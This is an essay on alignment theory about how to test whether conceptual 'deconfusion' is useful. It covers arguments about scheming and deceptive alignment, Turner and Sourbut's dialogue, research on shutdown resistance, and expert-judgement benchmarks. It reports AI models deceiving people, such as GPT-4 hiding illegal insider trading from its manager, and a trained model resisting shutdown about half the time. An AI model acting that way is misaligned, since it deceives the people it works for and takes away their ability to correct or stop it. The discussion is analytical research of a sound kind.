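Belrose and Pope showed that step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, but not that schemers are rare, and "no evidence" in their title is a stronger claim than they needed. On their argument, the probability of scheming still depends on what training favours, which researchers have to find out in some other way.

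### Whether goals are inner objects

Belrose and Pope's deeper objection was that the count treats a goal as a separate object that training puts inside the network, a view they called "goal realism". Their own view, "goal reductionism", is that a goal is a way for observers to summarize a network's behaviours. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask which of many hidden goals lies behind a network's good behaviour, because once we have described what it would do in every situation, there is nothing more to discover about its goals.

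A participant in the discussion of Krakovna and Kramar's result argued that we can talk about a system's goals without assuming that some part of it stores them, just as an object has momentum even if someone labels it with the wrong figure. The system only has to act consistently with the goal. Turner replied that one can always find a goal to fit behaviour after the fact, as earlier disputes about coherence had shown. He asked whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour in advance, which is a fair test for both sides. Reductionism about goals doesn't remove the danger, since a system that reliably gains power across many situations is dangerous whether or not researchers could find its goal inside it.

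In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a dialogue held in December 2023 and published in January 2025, Turner and Oliver Sourbut worked out how much they really disagreed. Turner had written that the arguments for deceptive alignment were flimsy. Sourbut thought this was plainly too strong, because language models had already deceived people in tests. In one experiment, GPT-4 acted as a stock trader, used an illegal tip and hid this from its manager.

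Sourbut then separated three claims that people had been conflating. The first is that a system plans for one outcome while pretending to go along with a person who wants another. The second is that this planning happens inside the network, not in the text it writes. The third is that the system plans for the same outcome in every context. Turner accepted the first claim for a language model that people have set up to act as an agent, and he thought there was evidence of some planning inside the network. He doubted only the combination of all three, a "homunculus" that pursues one secret aim even while it helps with mathematics homework. He thought that GPT-4, if asked for a poem, would presumably just write one.

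Sourbut suggested a middle position, in which a network might learn general planning machinery because it needs it to predict what people will do, and the context might then supply the goal. Further training could make one goal more or less permanent. Turner found this more plausible than the older argument that a single goal is simpler than many separate skills. But he warned Sourbut to be careful when someone drops one reason for a belief and soon finds another. Sourbut admitted that the older arguments might have influenced what he paid attention to.

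A reader of the dialogue complained that Turner had attributed to his opponents a view they didn't hold. The reader wrote that most of their scenarios involve people deliberately training an AI system to achieve outcomes, whereas Turner was criticizing a claim about systems trained mainly to predict text. Another reader answered with a recent quotation from Scott Alexander that seemed to express the worry Turner had described. Part of this dispute is about who believed what, which experiments on networks can't settle.

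The rest depends on how developers train their models. In 2024, Turner said his doubts didn't cover systems that people deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. Developers now reward models for completing long tasks on their own, so those doubts apply to much less of current AI than they did when he wrote. Turner and Sourbut had left open whether such training would make a model's goals more consistent from one context to the next. Researchers could test this by changing the task, the instructions and the tools, and checking whether the model keeps leaning towards the same outcome. Sourbut thought a model might be dangerous without having very consistent goals, and that about as much consistency as a person has would probably be enough.

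## How can one tell useful deconfusion from the feeling of clarity?

In 2018, Soares admitted that, for the moment, people would have to judge the deconfusion in MIRI's new work mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he didn't list the feats, so outsiders couldn't check for them. That left the researchers' own sense of becoming less confused, which Soares reported week after week in 2019. He gave up on the project a year later.

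### Why the feeling is weak evidence

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how accurately people judge their own understanding in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In the first of 12 studies, 16 graduate students rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood 48 things, including zips, flush toilets and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the devices work and rated themselves again. They also answered a question that anyone who understood the device should find easy, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Their ratings dropped over the course of these tasks. After reading an expert's explanation, they rated their new understanding higher, so they hadn't just lost confidence in general.

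In later studies, Rozenblit and Keil found a smaller drop for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and little or none for procedures and the plots of films. People usually notice when they don't know a capital, but they often don't notice that they can't explain how a lock works. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that this is partly because people seldom have to explain how things work, so they get little feedback. They also suggested that because an explanation has many levels, someone who knows the top one can feel that they know the rest. Deconfusion mostly produces explanations of this kind. A person can be satisfied that "a goal is what the system optimizes for" until someone asks what they would look for inside a network.

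In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that people often accept an explanation because it gives them a feeling of understanding, and that overconfidence and hindsight bias can both produce this feeling when the explanation is wrong. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think we could have predicted an outcome once we know it. It is a particular problem for deconfusion because a person who has adopted a new distinction finds it hard to remember how the question looked before. The old confusion seems foolish and the new answer obvious, whether or not the answer is any good.

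Another philosopher, Henk de Regt, replied in 2004 that understanding is different from the feeling of understanding. On his view, scientists understand a theory when they can use it, for example when they can see roughly what it implies without doing the full calculation. This suggests that ability is a better test of deconfusion than the feeling of clarity, because other people can check it.

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen explained how the feeling of clarity can also stop people from finding their mistakes. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they have thought enough, and Nguyen argues that they often use this feeling. Anyone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop too soon. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which offer an explanation for everything, and numerical rankings, which make difficult comparisons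 look easy. Researchers can accidentally mislead themselves in the same way, because a vocabulary that describes every possible result in the same few words will feel very clear. The critics made this complaint about explaining all of a model's behaviour by the character it is playing.

A well-chosen name can also create the feeling of clarity. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned about AI programs whose parts have names like "understand" or "goal". He suggested renaming such a part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still thought it understood something. *Danger of Suggestive Terminology* applies his warning to work on LessWrong. We can do the same test with concepts. If we renamed Everitt and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness "G0034", it would still show what share of its relevant ability a model had used. But if a definition of agency no longer seems to explain anything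 without the word "agency", most of the clarity comes from the word.

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) describes how formal definitions can make the problem of false clarity worse. A researcher finds an argument that seems to clarify a great deal, but then a colleague finds a weak point, or the argument turns out to be trivially true on one reading of its terms and trivially false on another. Disappointed, the researcher rushes to write down an equation, and is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that they study the equation and forget the concept it was supposed to capture. Shimi had done this with goal-directedness until John Wentworth pointed it out.

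Shimi advises being extremely suspicious of feeling certain about one's own formal definition. One remedy is to imagine that the definition has already failed and look for where. Shimi searched for cases in which a definition of goal-directedness could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. Another remedy is to build several simple models that contradict one another, which makes it hard to become attached to any of them. These precautions are sensible but don't guarantee success. Shimi praised Alex Turner's power-seeking theorems as an example of formal deconfusion done well, less than two years before Turner called them practically irrelevant to alignment.

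### How much a test can add

We can use invented numbers to see how little the feeling might tell us. Suppose that 10 percent of clarifications are useful, and that 90 percent of the useful ones and 60 percent of the useless ones feel clarifying. Out of 1,000 clarifications, 90 useful ones and 540 useless ones will feel clarifying. The chance that one of these is useful is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 540} \approx 14\%.$$

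The feeling has raised the chance only from 10 to 14 percent. Now suppose we have a further test that half of the useful ones and a tenth of the useless ones pass, however they feel. It lets through 45 of the 90 and 54 of the 540, so the chance rises to

$$\frac{45}{45 + 54} \approx 45\%.$$

A test is more informative when useful ideas are much more likely than useless ones to pass it. Useful ideas are only 1.5 times as likely as useless ones to feel clarifying, but five times as likely to pass the further test. A test can be informative even if it is hard to pass. This one rejects half of the useful ideas, and an idea that feels clarifying but fails the test still has about an 8 percent chance of being useful, so failing one demanding test is a poor reason to abandon an idea.

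If an idea also passed a second test with the same pass rates, the chance would rise to about 81 percent. This assumes that passing one test doesn't make a useless idea more likely to pass the next. But real tests often overlap. A theorem about an ideal agent may impress a mathematician, seem exact to a philosopher and win votes on a forum, all because it is elegant.

### Fit, usefulness and fruitfulness

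Shimi claimed that deconfusion is easier to check than most formal fundamental research, because it makes vague intuitions concrete and is always meant for an application. The standard depends on what the work produced. A handle, meaning a definition people can use, should fit the original intuitions and help with the application. A language should let people build the handles they wanted it for. A translation into a better understood field is good if it leads to good handles.

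Checking a definition against intuitions can reveal that it describes a different concept from the one people were asking about. But those intuitions are what people were confused about, so a good definition may have to contradict some of them. Cantor's account of infinity, for example, contradicts the strong intuition that a whole is always larger than its parts. A bad definition can also fit every familiar case and fail on new ones. Shimi suggested a harder version of this test, which is to show that the argument for a definition wouldn't support a different one equally well. In Shimi's view this is the difficult part, while almost anyone can produce a formal definition with practice.

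Usefulness is a better standard, but people can meet it too easily if they choose the application themselves. A reader of *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, apparently Wentworth, proposed trying at least three applications that seem as different as possible. Someone defining "optimization", for example, might try the definition on a chess program, a language model and natural selection. If the definition needs a special exception for each, it probably hasn't captured what they share.

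Languages are the easiest of Shimi's products to excuse before they have proved useful, because one can always say that the handles will come later. One way to limit this excuse is to ask whether a new vocabulary lets people divide their work. A participant in discussions of alignment plans said that nobody had yet split the problem into even two parts that people could work on almost independently. If a vocabulary made that possible, its value would be visible in how people worked before anyone had solved either part. The distinction between inner and outer alignment was a natural candidate, but people still argue about whether the two can be treated separately.

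Rudolf Carnap had set similar standards for explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Carnap gave simplicity the least weight and allowed the new concept to differ considerably from the old. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they departed from ordinary usage, but they could then make many general statements about fish that had been false when whales were included.

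Carnap called a concept fruitful if people can use it to state many general truths, which may be empirical laws or, for a logical concept, theorems. This test detects definitions that are precise but don't lead to further knowledge. For instance, we could define a "glorp" exactly as a neural network whose number of weights is divisible by 17, and no other fact about networks would follow. By contrast, replacing "warm" and "hot" with a number let physicists state laws connecting temperature to pressure, volume, melting and the efficiency of engines.

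Theorems are weaker evidence that a concept is fruitful when the concept is supposed to help with real systems. Turner's definition of power yielded a family of theorems, and logical induction has a long list of proved properties, so both did very well by Carnap's standard for a logical concept. But mathematicians can keep proving theorems about a concept without learning anything about trained networks. To be fruitful for alignment, a concept has to support general statements about those networks, such as one that predicts which of them will resist being shut down.

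The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication may not answer the original question. Someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand that concept, and replacing it with a scientific one changes the subject. For alignment, this is a good warning but a poor general objection, because developers don't need to preserve everything people mean by "goal". But if they replace it with "the utilities that best fit a model's stated choices", they can't assume that the model will work to bring about what it ranks highly. The experiment by Zhou and Ackerman suggests that it may not.

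### Trying to break a concept

Abram Demski's builder and breaker exercise tests concepts by using them in a plan. The Builder proposes a way to make an AI system safe and states the plan's assumptions. The Breaker looks for a plausible story in which an assumption fails. Demski thinks of the two as partners, with the Builder trying not to overlook a plan that would work and the Breaker trying not to accept one that wouldn't.

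Suppose a Builder's plan relies on an AI system learning what people want from their feedback. The Breaker points out that the system could instead learn to manipulate the people giving the feedback, since the same feedback is consistent with both. The Breaker isn't predicting that this will happen, and would also challenge a plan that relied on AI systems tampering with their own rewards, by asking what happens if one doesn't. The exercise therefore shows what a concept such as "reward" has to do for the plan to work. Here the Builder needs a way to distinguish the two things the system might have learned, so a definition that applies equally to both doesn't help.

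This exercise is good at exposing vague words and assumptions nobody had noticed. It works much less well when the players share a blind spot. If each of five critics independently has a 30 percent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If they all learned the subject from the same few essays, the chance could be closer to 70 percent, however many there are. The exercise can also lead people to reject good ideas if, as Turner complained, they treat a merely possible failure as decisive.

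### Whether people can use it separately

Soares argued that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, as Cantor's ideas did. If so, it should be possible to give two people a concept, ask them to apply it independently, and compare their answers. Yudkowsky likes to retell Richard Feynman's story about a class discussing "essential objects". Feynman asked whether a brick was one, intending to move on to harder cases. The students turned out to have different ideas of what an essential object was, although they had been talking as if they agreed.

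Statisticians have a standard way to score such a comparison, known as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two researchers sort 100 systems into agents and non-agents, and agree on 80 of them. If each calls 80 percent of the systems agents, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

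Low agreement would be strong evidence that a concept is still confused, or at least that nobody has explained it well. High agreement is weaker evidence of usefulness, because people can agree perfectly on how to apply a useless category, and students of the same teacher can share a mistake. It helps to choose people from different backgrounds and to include difficult cases, since people will agree on whether a chess program and a stone are agents under almost any definition.

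Early-stage research also has trouble passing this test, because a researcher may have a useful sense of a problem before being able to convey it, as Faraday perhaps did before Maxwell. But as long as only the inventor can use an idea, nobody else can tell whether it is an illusion, and the inventor may not be able to either. Soares's team at MIRI seldom found out whether it was making progress.

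### Predictions made in advance

In 2021, Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky what his theory of "consequentialist" reasoning had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI system able to make very powerful plans would have to reason this way, meaning roughly that it would search for actions that lead to a result it scores highly. He thought this kind of reasoning would carry over between tasks, much as a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

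Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to discover Neptune. Probability theory hasn't led to a discovery like that, but people rightly trust it anyway because it is a different sort of idea. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking Newton to prove that calculus was valuable by showing them a valuable object it had produced. He thought it was better to ask how we know that a real thing comes close to the abstraction.

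Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense. The financier George Soros has a theory of "reflexivity", and if Soros said that some event followed from it, Ngo would have no way to check. He felt much the same when Yudkowsky attributed a prediction to consequentialism. A full explanation would have helped most, but it was difficult to give, so he asked for impressive predictions instead, for the same reason that people ask others to bet on their stated beliefs. He placed the theory of evolution between probability theory and gravity, since it is partly a new way of thinking and partly a claim about the world. He also noted that people easily go wrong when they extend it to culture.

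Yudkowsky's distinction is sound for pure mathematics, but he used consequentialism to forecast what trained systems would do, and such a forecast can be wrong. His own preferred question also needs evidence about networks, because reflecting on ideal planners can't show how closely a given network resembles one. Agency seems to belong with evolution in Ngo's scheme. Defenders of the concept of agency can fairly refuse to be judged like astronomers, but they still have to show that the concept applies.

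The same discussion shows why vague forecasts are a poor test. Ngo thought that an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the wider world. Yudkowsky thought Ngo underestimated how much theorem-proving has in common with other powerful thinking. But he allowed that a shallower system might prove one very hard theorem through sheer memory and search, and said his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little". Levent Alpöge has since used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had said beforehand what result would count against him, so Yudkowsky could point out that Claude is a general model that also writes software and carries out long tasks, and Ngo could reply that nobody has shown that skill at mathematics gave it goals of its own.

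A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a concept if people without the concept would have thought it unlikely. If they would have given it a 10 percent chance, its success can multiply the odds in favour of the concept by ten, compared with at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if they would have given it 90 percent. When only the concept's inventor can derive the prediction, the success may have come from the inventor's intuition rather than the concept. One could raise this doubt about Turner's informal prediction for the maze-running network.

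A failed prediction can also show that a concept has some content. Cullen and colleagues trained a language model that resisted shutdown about half the time, and they could tell that something had gone wrong only because Thornley's theory predicted almost no resistance.

### Changed experiments and later reviews

Another test is whether a concept caused someone to run a different experiment or build something differently. This directly measures what defenders of deconfusion promise, and it doesn't require agreement about the nature of agents. But it depends on what would have happened without the concept, which nobody can observe. Experimenters sometimes add a theorist's vocabulary only after finishing their work, as Gao and colleagues did with the four kinds of Goodhart's law.

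It is easier to tell whether a concept influenced an experiment when the design contains a feature that makes no sense without the concept, such as the penalty for repeating the same length of run in Thornley's method. Experimenters can also help by recording in advance which alternatives they considered and why they chose one. But a false concept can change experiments just as thoroughly as a true one, so one has to look at the results to judge whether the influence was good. For example, the Franklin Institute's tests of the hydrogen theory of boiler explosions were worthwhile although the theory was wrong.

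Some benefits take longer to appear. In LessWrong's annual review, users vote on posts that are at least a year old and write reviews of them. By then, the first excitement has had time to fade, reviewers can report whether they have used an idea since, and authors have had a chance to change their minds.

Few examples of deconfusion get this attention. LessWrong's *Deconfusion* page lists 36 posts, of which 29 show no reviews, though five of those 29 date from 2025 and may not have come up for review yet. Of the 16 reviews shown on the page, eight are of *Simulators* and three are of *Reward is not the optimization target*, the two posts with the most votes. The review therefore mostly re-examines ideas that were already popular, and the reviewers belong to the community that made them popular. Ideas that failed without much notice will usually have no review recording the failure.

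One can also judge past work by its citations, which takes less effort because it needs no experts. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, and treats this as a sign of how much each one "unblocked" its field. But researchers also cite papers to disagree with them, or because everyone else does, so it is hard to tell from citations whether people use a concept or merely talk about it.

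### How well experts judge research

Most of these tests eventually need an expert to judge whether something fits, helps or matters. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experts agree about AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

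Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion didn't improve agreement overall, which was 49 percent afterwards. But agreement was 68 percent for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, compared with 59 percent for those held with strong confidence before it. The samples are small, with only 65 comparisons behind the 68 percent. The results suggest that a feeling of certainty carries some information once a colleague has had a chance to challenge it. This is roughly what one would expect from Rozenblit and Keil's students, who judged themselves more cautiously after trying to explain.

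Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that even with the close calls removed, other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answers only 77 percent of the time, or 83 percent for the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

AI models did worse. The best, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference in 60 percent of pairs. Random guessing on 92 pairs would typically score within about 5 percentage points of 50, so this is only just distinguishable from chance. The models did worse partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its own question, although the instructions told them not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent. Sarah Wang (November 2026),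 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, reran the test and found that two other new models scored near chance. So far, people can't rely on AI to judge research directions the way experts do.

It is less clear whether the experts were right. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues studied recordings of the discussions and attributed 17 percent of disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, which more time might fix. But they attributed 23 percent to different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and 21 percent to different weightings of importance, novelty and the chance of success. All the proposals were for empirical research, which at least specifies something to measure. Experts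 would probably agree less about a proposal to clarify the concept of agency.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgement by results, so it doesn't rely on opinions. A model works on eight open-ended AI research problems, designing one experiment after another and interpreting the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. A model that matches an expert's score with half the compute counts as having twice the expert's judgement. The baseline was the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the contrast suggests that judgement is easier to demonstrate, and perhaps to learn, when experiments supply the answers.

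Researchers could test a concept in a similar way. They could explain a distinction to a random half of a group, give everyone the same problem about a trained network, and compare how much computing time each half's experiments take. If people who know the distinction between having a skill and using it need 20 hours of computing to find out why a model fails, and the others need 40, the distinction has doubled their efficiency. The comparison group would need an equally long lesson on something else, so that encouragement alone couldn't explain the difference. This test would work for concepts that help with existing models, but not for a concept whose only purpose is to prevent a disaster with much more powerful AI, because nobody has a safe set of such problems with known answers.

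The table below applies some of these tests to concepts from alignment theory, and the tests often give conflicting results. "Separate use" means whether different people could apply the concept and get the same answer. Those entries are mostly judgements based on the definitions, since few people have run the comparison.

| Concept | Fruitful? | Attempts to break it | Separate use | Advance prediction | Changed a design? | Later view |
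|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | In mathematics | Proofs stand | Yes, exact | None about networks | No known case | Top grade from MIRI |
| Four kinds of Goodhart's law | Somewhat | "Adversarial" seems too broad | Partly; kinds look alike in data | None specific | Helped interpret results | Error tails more useful |
| Mesa-optimization | Led to work on wrong goals | Inner/outer split disputed | Hard; search is difficult to detect | Capable systems with wrong goals | Yes, game experiments | Simpler version in use |
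| No preference between run lengths | Theorems and a reward rule | Key step still speculative | Yes, count choices | Almost no resistance; 47% found | Yes, training method | Too early |
| Simulators | Vocabulary for personas | Weaker for task-trained models | Unclear | Loose fit with later results | Probably not | Widely reviewed |
| Power-seeking theorems | In mathematics | Link to training disputed | Yes, exact | Weak for real networks | No known case | Rejected by Turner |
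| Reward as reinforcement, not goal | Explains some odd training results | Narrowed to certain methods | Disputed for cheating models | Few pure reward-seekers; unsettled | Probably, in Turner's work | Core mostly accepted |
| Having a skill versus using it | Scores similar across tasks | Covers only goals given in prompts | Yes, by formula | None specific | Yes, a new measure | Too early |
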